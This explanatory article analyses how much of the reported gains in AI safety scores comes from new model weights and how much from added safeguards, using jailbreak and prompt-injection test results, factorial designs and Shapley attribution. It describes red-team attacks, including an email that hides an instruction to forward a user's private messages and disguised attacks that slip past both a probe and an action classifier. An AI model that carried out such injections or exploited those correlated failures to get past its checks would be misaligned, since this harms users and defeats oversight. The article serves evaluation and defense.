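# Separating the effects of new models and added safeguards in reported AI safety gains

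## What does a reported safety number measure?

Companies that develop large language models test each release for safety and publish the results, usually in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Most of the results are percentages, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused, the share of harmless requests it refused, and the share of attacks that succeeded. When a percentage improves from one release to the next, the new model is often only partly responsible, because companies tend to change other things at the same time, such as the instructions the model reads before every conversation, the filters around it, and occasionally the test itself.

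A safety score measures whatever combination of model and scaffolding the testers ran. Strictly speaking, a model is only the trained network, and its weights are the numbers fixed by training. Scaffolding is everything else in a product: standing instructions, tools, routing between models, and the safeguards a company adds to prevent harm.

### One set of weights, two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an unusually clear example of how safeguards can change a model's behaviour. The two have identical weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The two can behave very differently. In a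 test of building working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic reported no score for Fable 5.1 because Fable 5.1's classifiers are triggered by all tests of this kind, and an older model answers instead.

The same model name can refer to different setups. In most of Anthropic's tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with no safeguards, although the version customers can get access to has some. In the card's chapter on harmful requests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API (the programming interface for developers) without standing instructions, and "Fable 5.1" means the model on the consumer site claude.ai with them. Neither setup in that chapter includes the further safeguards that run in production.

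A product can also keep its name when its configuration changes. Anthropic introduced the pairing in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then suspended access to both. When they returned, Fable 5 had a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocks, "in over 99% of cases", the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse.) A jailbreak score from before the change therefore described a system that users no longer had. The change log of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 likewise notes that certain concerns applied to a prior version of the safeguards. The current pair, from November 2026, has the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,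 by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), gives the more permissive safeguards of Mythos as the only difference. A safety score therefore applies to a specific configuration, which the product's name alone does not identify.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward her private messages to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads while doing a task.

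Before a user's request reaches the model, the product adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. A company can rewrite this text in an afternoon, and it can affect safety results substantially. On Anthropic's test of single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt, using the same weights. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%.

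The next part is a check on the input, which Anthropic does in two stages for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it works. Anything the probe flags goes to a classifier, a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic can retrain the classifier on new attacks, make it more or less strict, or change which topics are allowed, without changing the main model. Fable 5.1, for example, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. The probe is harder to separate from the main model than the classifier is, because it reads activations that the model's weights produce. A company that changes the weights would have to check that the probe still works.

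The model now starts on the task, with or without "thinking", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Thinking is a setting, although some products fix it. Fable 5.1, for example, always thinks. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, attacks on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking on and 3.57% with it off, although the weights were the same.

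The company chooses which tools the model has and what they can access. To read the inbox, the model makes a tool call, which returns the emails. A prompt injection probe can inspect this result and flag the hidden instruction before the model acts on it. If the probe misses the instruction and the model follows it, the model will try to forward the messages, but a classifier on actions can still block that tool call. Anthropic combines these two checks in what it calls auto mode, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. Although the checks act at different points, only testing can show whether they fail independently, since a well-disguised instruction might get past the probe and also lead to an action that looks ordinary.

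The product can also check the answer before the user sees it. If one of the classifiers flags a problem, the product may refuse, or it may fall back to an older or weaker model. Fable 5.1 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for biology. The company can choose a different fallback model or none. Anthropic ran some of its launch tests of Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead. At launch, the fallback was used in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use, but it can produce most of the answers in a safety test made up of suspicious requests.

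Testers can switch many of these parts on and off, and they sometimes test a combination that no customer can use. For its browser tests, Anthropic turned off the injection probes in Claude Cowork to see how the model did without them, even though the probes always run in the product. This is a sensible way to study the model, but the results are a poor guide to the risk Cowork users face.

### What the weights already contain

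Even with all the scaffolding removed, a safety gain can have several causes, because several parts of training shape the weights. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast, filtered mix of web pages, other datasets and machine-written text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by teaching it to follow instructions in general and partly by teaching it to decline harmful requests. A new set of weights may resist attacks better because of changes to any of these. For example, an agent that has become better at keeping track of who asked for what might ignore more injected instructions, even without extra safety training.

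Developers can partly separate the effects combined in a safety number by testing a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse. Anthropic asked a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to run a simulated political influence campaign. Its median scores over eight runs at the highest difficulty were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5 had scored 24.0 and 23.5 on the same scenarios. The fully trained versions of both models refused to take part. Each shares most of its training with its helpful-only version, so the refusals came largely from the harmlessness training and the ability from everything else. The comparison therefore shows that ability rose from one release to the next, but it cannot show whether the safety training improved, because both fully trained models refused.

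### Refusals, attempts and scenarios

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a system turns down. A system that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests that the system also turns down. For harmful requests, Anthropic instead reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm. A response can include a refusal and still fail this test. In several conversations about illegal drugs, the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, and the graders marked those responses as failures.

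Attacks need other measures because an attacker can try more than once. The attack success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. The rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt works. Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a scenario works, averaged over the scenarios. For example, two hypothetical systems each face ten scenarios with 20 attempts per scenario, and six attempts succeed against each system. All six successes against system A occur in one scenario, while those against system B occur in six different scenarios.

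| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 6 of 200 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Success per scenario | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Success within 10 attempts | about 10% | 30% |

The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one email to a thousand inboxes cares about the success rate per attempt, while someone who can keep working on a single target cares about the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. The two figures can differ widely. In Anthropic's test of screen-operating agents, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) but in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%).

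If every attempt had the same chance p of working, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, an attacker who made 200 attempts would get through about 87% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for 392 attempts and gets 98%. It does so to examine an earlier study, which reported that one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%, against the same version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The first method was scored on the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the rival on a single response, so the gap may reflect the counting more than the methods.

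The formula can be badly wrong because real attempts are not independent draws with one fixed chance of success. On a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on and no fallback. At that rate, the formula gives at least one success in about 45% of scenarios, or 18, but Anthropic recorded 7. The successes clustered because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. In general, for a given average chance per attempt, the more that chance varies between scenarios, the fewer scenarios attackers eventually break. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, 200 attempts at each scenario break no more of them than one attempt does.

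Two systems with the same single-attempt success rate can differ a great deal against a persistent attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, which control how random the output is. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the randomness. This happened because many requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough over 49 draws.

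If every attempt had the same chance of breaking any request, the share of requests not yet broken would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreak results in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law instead. That quantity is close to the unbroken share once the share is small. A power law falls much more slowly than an exponential, and the slower decline is consistent with some requests being very hard, but not impossible, to break.

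An attack success rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive test refines its attacks in response to what the target does. Anthropic reports both for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a static set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, and in its coding scenarios an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time. When Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts per scenario, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. The injection probes were off in both tests. Shade is only partly adaptive, since Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged. Another of Anthropic's tests is more adaptive, giving the attacker 400 calls to the system, telling it when a safeguard has blocked it, and letting it go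 back to try something else. An adaptive score is a better guide to how a system would fare against a determined adversary, but a stronger attacker will raise the score even if the system hasn't changed. Most tests also leave out the risk of detection that real attackers face when they make repeated attempts.

Finally, a judge has to decide which responses count as successes, and in large tests the judge is usually a program. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which the same requests were sent to a model several times unchanged. The success rate was 100% with a judge that only looked for phrases of refusal, 50% with a language model as judge, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is a, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures,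 the measured rate will average t·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts failures for the first system, and does the reverse for the second.

### Is the model safer, is the product safer, or did the test get easier?

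A better safety score can reflect a safer model, a safer product, or an easier test, and checking each possibility requires a different comparison. Changing the weights while keeping the scaffolding and the test the same shows whether the model is safer. Comparing the old and new systems as users actually get them, including any fallbacks, shows whether the product is safer. Running an unchanged system on the old and new versions of the test shows whether the test got easier.

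Within a single release, the measured change in safety can depend on whether the test includes a system prompt. On single harmful requests without one, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time and Fable 5.1 94.67%, so the newer weights did somewhat worse on this test. With the claude.ai system prompt, the two scored 99.54% and 99.53%, which on their own would suggest that nothing had changed. Neither pair of scores measures the safety of the full product, because Anthropic ran both tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in production. Anthropic also notes that routine updates to its evaluations have changed older models' scores since earlier cards, so the comparable Fable 5 score is the one in the September card, not the one published in June.

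## How can an improvement be divided between the model and its safeguards?

To separate the effect of a new model from that of a new safeguard, testers need results for the old and new models, each with the safeguard off and on. The four scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, each with and without the claude.ai system prompt, follow this two-by-two design. It is the smallest kind of factorial design, where testers measure every combination of the changes they want to study. Medical researchers use the same design when they test two treatments in one trial by giving patients treatment A, treatment B, both or neither.

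Anthropic published such a set in July 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan's Shade attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The targets included Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with prompt injection probes off and on. With thinking on, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number of scenarios with at least one success, were:

| Model | Probes off | Probes on |
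|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40 scenarios) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |

Suppose a company had offered Opus 4.8 without probes and then replaced it with Opus 5 plus probes. The success rate per attempt would have fallen by 6.85 percentage points, from 7.03% to 0.18%. The question is how much of that fall to credit to the model.

### Why the first and last scores are not enough

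If a company published only the 7.03% and the 0.18%, readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the probes. Opus 5 might have been exactly as easy to attack as Opus 4.8, with the probes stopping nearly every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, or the probes might have been useless. Either case could produce the same two scores, and running more attempts would only make those scores more precise.

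In symbols, let M be 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one, and let S be 1 with the probes on and 0 with them off. The following equation fits any four rates exactly:

rate = b + m·M + s·S + i·M·S

Here b is the starting rate, m is the effect of the new model without probes, s is the effect of the probes on the old model, and i is the interaction, the extent to which the effect of one change depends on the other. The four scores together determine these four unknowns, but the first and last alone give only b and the sum m + s + i. Data from many releases may not separate the effects either, because companies often add safeguards when they release more capable models.

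For the Opus figures, m is −6.47 points, s is −4.94 and i is +4.56. The term i is the interaction, which *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines as the rate with both treatments, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. The main effect of a change is the average of its effects with and without the other change. The new model lowered the rate by 6.47 points without probes and by 1.91 points with them, so its main effect is a fall of 4.19 points. The main effect of the probes is a fall of 2.66 points.

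### Changing the model first or second

If the company changes the model first, the rate falls from 7.03% to 0.56%, and the model accounts for 94% of the total fall. If the company adds the probes first, the rate falls to 2.09%, and changing the model afterwards accounts for only 28%. The shares differ because either change alone would have prevented many of the same successes, and all of those are counted towards whichever change comes first. Of the total fall of 6.85 percentage points, 1.91 requires the new model, 0.38 requires the probes, and either change alone would have achieved the remaining 4.56.

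The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a group's winnings, averages each change's effect over both orders. It assigns 61% of the fall to the model and 39% to the probes, which splits the overlap equally. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) explains the opposite case, in which two features do nothing separately but improve performance together, so they share the credit equally because neither contributes more than the other. With only two changes, the Shapley value of each equals its main effect.

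A Shapley share doesn't predict the effect of changing the system. If a company is considering switching off the probes on Opus 5, it should expect doing so to raise attack success by 0.38 points, roughly tripling it. The probes' Shapley value of 2.66 points is irrelevant to that decision.

The average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes to Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for flagging harmful prompts: fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples and having it write a short analysis before its verdict. The original classifier caught 51.3% of disguised harmful prompts. It caught 48.7% with the analysis alone, 84.5% with fine-tuning alone, and 92.1% with both. Adding the analysis therefore lowered the score by 2.6 points without fine-tuning and raised it by 7.6 points with fine-tuning, and these effects average to a Shapley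 value of +2.5 points. The comparison is imperfect because the combined version had practised writing analyses in training, and the team trained each version only once.

A larger factorial experiment shows the same problem across models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffolding. One kind, map-reduce, splits a task among several calls to the model and then merges the answers. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Meta's Llama 4's by 18.8. The average fall was partly because map-reduce dropped the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions it passed on, so the model was answering a different question.

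### Percentage points or ratios?

The Opus figures look simpler as ratios. The new model cut the attack success rate by a factor of 12.6 without probes and 11.6 with them. The probes cut it by a factor of 3.4 on the old model and 3.1 on the new one, so with either model they let through about 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

If the new model and the probes each multiply the attack success rate by a constant ratio, the number of percentage points that one removes depends on whether the other is present. The probes removed 4.94 points from the old model's rate, but they could not remove that many from the new model's rate of 0.56%. If the starting rate is p, the new model multiplies it by r, and the probes multiply it by s, then the interaction in points is p(1 − r)(1 − s). This is zero only if p is zero or one of the changes has no effect. For the Opus figures, the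 formula gives about 4.5 points, close to the measured 4.56.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, written for epidemiologists, explains that when two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of two scales, additive or multiplicative. A claim that a model and a safeguard "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

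Taking the logarithm of each rate before averaging turns the Shapley value into a way of dividing ratios. The total reduction, a factor of 39, then splits into a factor of about 12 for the model and 3.2 for the probes, and the model's share is 68%. Counting the scenarios that attackers broke at least once gives another answer again:

| What is divided | Model changed first | Model changed second | Shapley average |
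|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, percentage points | 94% | 28% | 61% |
| Success per attempt, logarithms | 69% | 67% | 68% |
| Number of scenarios broken | 53% | 58% | 55% |

For scenarios, the pattern of interaction is reversed. The new model saved 10 scenarios without probes and 11 with them, so its effect hardly depends on the probes when measured as a difference. Measured as a ratio, its effect is much larger with probes (a factor of 3.75) than without them (1.8).

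The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points are better for estimating how many users an attack will harm, because the number of victims is proportional to them. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* cites a similar argument by Rothman and others that the additive scale makes more sense for judging interactions. Ratios are more useful for guessing how the probes will do on the next model, if the ratio is stable.

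A safeguard's effect often differs between models. In September, Anthropic reported results for a stronger version of Shade on the same 40 scenarios. The probes cut its success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% on Opus 5, a factor of 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% on Claude Sonnet 5, a factor of 1.2. The difference remains when the results are converted to odds (successes divided by failures), which have no upper limit as the success rate nears 100%. In odds, the factors are 45 and 1.3. An older model answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5 in that test, so the difference may not come only from the two models.

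### Systems with more than two parts

A real product may have new weights, a new system prompt, a probe, a classifier and a fallback. For n components, let v(S) be the improvement when only the components in a set S are new. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is what component i adds once the components in S are in place. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those components come before i. With three components, for example, a component's effect when it comes first has a weight of 1/3, its effects after each of the others alone have 1/6 each, and its effect when it comes last has 1/3. A factorial main effect gives all four the same weight, so with three or more components the two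 measures can differ.

*Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which applies the method to changes in business and other measures, lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The shares add up to the total, and a component that never changes anything gets nothing. Two components that always contribute equally get equal shares. If the outcome is the sum of two measures, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two. None of these properties helps to choose between points and logarithms.

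They also don't determine what counts as one component. Suppose a model and two classifiers could each stop every attack alone. Each would get a third of the credit. If the company described the two classifiers as a single safeguard, the model and that safeguard would each get half. The company could therefore raise the model's share from 33% to 50% without changing the product.

Researchers have already used Shapley values to divide AI progress between causes. Most of the estimates in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributed between 30% and 55% of the gains in image classification to greater computing power. The paper used Shapley values because its model was nonlinear, so it could not simply compare coefficients. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed 60–95% of the gains in language modelling to computing power and 5–40% to better algorithms. *On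 the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on such divisions, arguing that the value of an algorithm depends strongly on the scale at which people use it and on what they compare it with. It estimates by extrapolation that two innovations whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains it measured. Credit for gains that depend on both the algorithm and the scale could go to either, and the same is true of gains that depend on both a model and its probes.

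A full factorial design tests every combination of old and new components, so n components need 2ⁿ configurations. Six components need 64 configurations, or 512,000 attempts at the July test's 8,000 attempts per configuration. Several designs need fewer attempts, but none measures everything a full factorial design does.

The usual ablation study is leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time from the finished system and needs only n + 1 configurations. It misses overlap between components. For the Opus figures, it attributes 1.91 points to the model and 0.38 to the probes, together only a third of the 6.85-point fall. The shortfall can be much smaller. In an example from *MACIE* (2025), on explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, separate credits for two agents summed to 10.00 when the total was 10.20. But if two safeguards stop exactly the same attacks, leave-one-out gives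 neither any credit, and a company that removed both on that evidence would lose all the protection they provided. Adding each component separately to the old system instead counts overlap twice, and for the Opus figures the credits total 11.41 points.

Changing the components one after another, from the old system to the new, also takes n + 1 configurations. The credits do add up, but they depend on the order, as the 94% and 28% show. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which studies the settings of machine-learning programs, replaces this kind of ablation with tests of all subsets to capture interactions. A compromise is to average the results over a random sample of orders. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) traces such sampling to Shapley in 1960. Sampling estimates the shares without bias but leaves some random error.

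A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. With a model, a probe and a classifier, testers could run four of the eight combinations, one for each change alone and one with all three together. To estimate the effect of the model, they would compare the average of the two runs with the new model to the average of the two without it. Suppose the new model makes no difference, the original attack success rate is 10%, and the probe and the classifier each stop every attack. The runs with the new model score 10% and 0%, and those without it score 0% and 0%, so the new model appears to raise the rate by 5 points. This apparent effect comes from the overlap between the two safeguards. Designs with more runs can reduce the problem. With six components, 16 well-chosen configurations are enough to separate every main effect from the interactions between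 pairs, but not to separate all of those interactions from each other.

### Do two layers fail independently?

Anthropic says in the July card that the two layers of auto mode, the injection probes and the action classifier, "fail independently". If so, an attack's chance of getting past both is the product of its chances of getting past each, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

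Now suppose that 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are well disguised, and that each layer misses 5% of the crude ones and 55% of the disguised ones. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently on attacks of the same kind, both miss 0.25% of the crude attacks and about 30% of the disguised ones. Together these make up 3.25% of all attacks, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying the two overall miss rates. An attacker who learned to send only disguised attacks would succeed about 30% of the time. In the extreme case, where exactly the same attacks beat both layers, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

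The published browser results don't show whether the layers are independent. Against Opus 4.8 with thinking, 31.5% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards and 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,290, with auto mode. Together, the two layers let through about one in 400 of the attacks that would have worked. Two independent layers that each missed 5% would do that, but so would one excellent layer paired with a useless one. To find out, testers would need to run the probes alone and the classifier alone. Better still, they could record what both layers flag without blocking anything, and count how often both miss the same attack.

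The coding results allow a rough check of whether the probes work equally well against attacks that beat different models. The probes let through about 30% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.8. Applying that share to Opus 5 predicts a rate of 0.17% with probes, and Gray Swan measured 0.18%. For Claude Mythos 5, whose rate without probes was 0.45%, the same calculation predicts 0.13%, but Gray Swan measured 0.41%. Perhaps the few attacks that beat Mythos 5 were mostly ones the probes also miss. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 when the probes were on.

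### Why the attacker has to start again for each configuration

Holding the attack constant, as a factorial design usually does, can give the wrong estimate of a safeguard's effect. Suppose one attack succeeds 40% of the time against a bare model and 2% of the time when a filter is added, while a second attack succeeds 25% of the time in both cases. Testing with only the first attack suggests that the filter lowers the success rate by 38 percentage points. But a sensible attacker would switch to the second attack once the filter was on, so the rate would fall only from 40% to 25%, or 15 points. To measure this, testers have to optimise the attacker separately against each configuration, with the same budget, and compare the best results.

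Gray Swan did not do this in the July coding test, where Shade had practised on earlier models. Opus 5 may therefore appear more robust partly because it differs from those models, which would inflate the model's share of the improvement. If Shade never practised against the probes, the probes' share is inflated too.

There is evidence that the effect can be large. Anthropic notes that models targeted in Gray Swan's public competitions typically do worse on the resulting attacks because competitors tailor the attacks to them. It therefore left those models out of its September comparison. The stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate against Opus 5 without probes from 2.68% to 90.93%. The 2.68% figure includes fallbacks, unlike July's 0.56%.

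Fixed attacks are still useful for the narrower question of how well a configuration resists existing attacks. That resistance matters against an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of strangers without knowing what protects them.

### How precise are the shares?

At the July rates, about 562 of 8,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without probes and about 167 of 8,000 succeeded with them. Against Opus 5, the counts were about 45 and 14, again out of 8,000 each. If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the factor by which the probes reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 would be about 1.8 to 5.9. But the 14 successes came from only four scenarios, and testers learn little about other scenarios from further attempts at the same one.

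Clustering increases the variance by a factor called the design effect, which is roughly 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. With 200 attempts per scenario and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 11, so 8,000 attempts give about as much information as 730 independent ones.

The published scenario counts imply a minimum for the design effect, since clustering is weakest when the successes are spread evenly over the broken scenarios. That minimum is about 11 for Opus 4.8 without probes and 7 with them, and between 2 and 3 for Opus 5. When rates are small, the variance of the logarithm of their ratio is about d₁/x₁ + d₂/x₂, where x is the number of successes in each configuration and d is the design effect. Using these minimums widens the interval for the probes' factor on Opus 5 to about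 1.1 to 9. The interval for the new model's factor without probes is about 7 to 21, so Opus 5 was clearly much more robust against this attacker. The close match between the ratios is much less certain, because similar figures could have arisen even if the probes were three times as effective on either model as on the other.

These intervals treat the four configurations as separate samples, although all four used the same 40 scenarios. Testers who have the results for each scenario could get better intervals by bootstrapping. They would draw 40 scenarios at random with replacement, keep the four results for each scenario together, recalculate the Shapley shares, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the shares would account for both the clustering and the shared scenarios.

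A mistake in the July test gives another idea of the noise. Gray Swan later found that its runs of Opus 5 labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, so they amount to a second run of almost the same test, though the thinking settings may have differed. Without probes, 0.41% of attempts succeeded and 8 scenarios broke in the mislabelled runs, compared with 0.56% and 13 in the correctly labelled run. Using the 0.41% would change the new model's factor from 12.6 to 17 and the probes' factor on Opus 5 from 3.1 to 2.3.

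Ratios can't divide an improvement when no attack succeeds, as happened with Opus 5 in auto mode over 1,290 browser attempts, because the estimated factor is infinite and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Testers can still give an upper limit for the success rate. With zero successes in n independent trials, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, or 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent. If only the 129 scenarios were independent of each other, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios might still be breakable.

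## How much of the fall in prompt injection came from new models?

Anthropic has tested most of its 2026 models with and without safeguards, both as agents in a web browser and as agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the computer tests, the new model accounts for most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In the browser tests, safeguards stop almost every attack on either model, so the new model's share of the improvement ranges from 88% to almost nothing, depending on whether the new model or the safeguards are counted first.

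### Browser attacks in July 2026

In the browser test, an agent works on web pages that contain hidden instructions, which it sees as text or in screenshots. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, developed the attacks. Anthropic used 129 scenarios that it had kept out of training and made 10 attempts at each, 1,290 in all. A program in each scenario checked whether the attack had worked. Each model ran first with no safeguards and then in auto mode, with both the injection probes and the action classifier. With thinking on, the July results were:

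| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129 scenarios) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% |

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded more than thirty times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. With auto mode, the two models differed by a single attempt. Judging by the right-hand column, all four models may be about equally safe for people who use them in auto mode, at least against these attacks. They are not equally safe for a developer who builds a browser agent on the API, where, as VentureBeat points out, the models come without the product's safeguards.

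News coverage tends to credit the model. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, relies on the zero in the right-hand column, though the article adds that the result applies to Anthropic's own software. Mythos 5 also scored zero, but without safeguards attacks on it succeeded almost 30% of the time. Opus 4.8 had already come within one attempt of zero. The better evidence for Opus 5 is its 3.70% without safeguards, a large improvement on 31.5%, though about one attack in 27 still worked.

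Even the left-hand column may overstate how well the newer models resist prompt injection. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on the other models. VentureBeat's description of an attacker that "adapted in real time" is true only of the original work on Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models, so Opus 5 might do worse against red-teamers who had spent the same effort on it. However, the attacks worked well against Mythos 5, which is also newer than Opus 4.7, so they haven't simply gone out of date.

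### When almost no attack succeeds

If a company had replaced an unprotected Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in auto mode, the attack success rate would have fallen by 31.5 percentage points, to zero. If it had changed the model first, the model would account for 27.8 points, or 88% of the fall. If it had turned on auto mode first, the model would account for only 0.08 points, or less than 1%. The Shapley average of the two orders gives the model 44%, but nearly all of that comes from splitting equally the reduction that either change could have made alone. Using ratios instead doesn't resolve the dependence on order, because one of the four rates is zero.

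With auto mode on, every model scores zero, the lowest possible score, so the test can't show any remaining differences between them (a floor effect). Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios rules out only success rates above about 2.3% and does little to distinguish between lower rates. A system with a true rate of 1% would score zero more than a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% would almost always do so.

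The test would have to be much larger to compare the models with auto mode on. Auto mode let through about one in 400 of the attacks that beat Opus 4.8, though that rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single successful attempt. If auto mode let through the same share of the attacks that beat the other models, the expected number of successes in 1,290 attempts would be about 0.9 for Mythos 5, 0.1 for Opus 5 and 0.03 for Sonnet 5. On this rough estimate, Anthropic would need around 11,000 attempts to expect one success against Opus 5, and more than 40,000 for Sonnet 5. It would probably be cheaper to have red-teamers develop new attacks against auto mode itself, so that enough succeed to compare the models again.

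### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5

The clearest division between model and safeguards comes from an earlier browser test. In November 2025, around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic published success rates for four models alone, with its old browser safeguards, and with improved ones. An automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and each rate came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts:

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
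|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For a user who moved from Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones, the success rate of attacks fell from 10.8% to 1.4%. Most of that fall came from the improved safeguards. The new model's Shapley share is about 20% in percentage points and 16% in logarithms. Even when the model changes first, the order that favours it, its share in points is only 34%. The old safeguards had lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 points.

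These figures are not comparable with those from 2026, because Anthropic later replaced the test. By May 2026, newer models had reached nearly zero on the old version, and Anthropic introduced the 129 scenarios with the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported these results with thinking on:

| Model | Without safeguards | With the safeguards of May 2026 | Share of successful attacks that safeguards let through |
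|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 47% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 41% |

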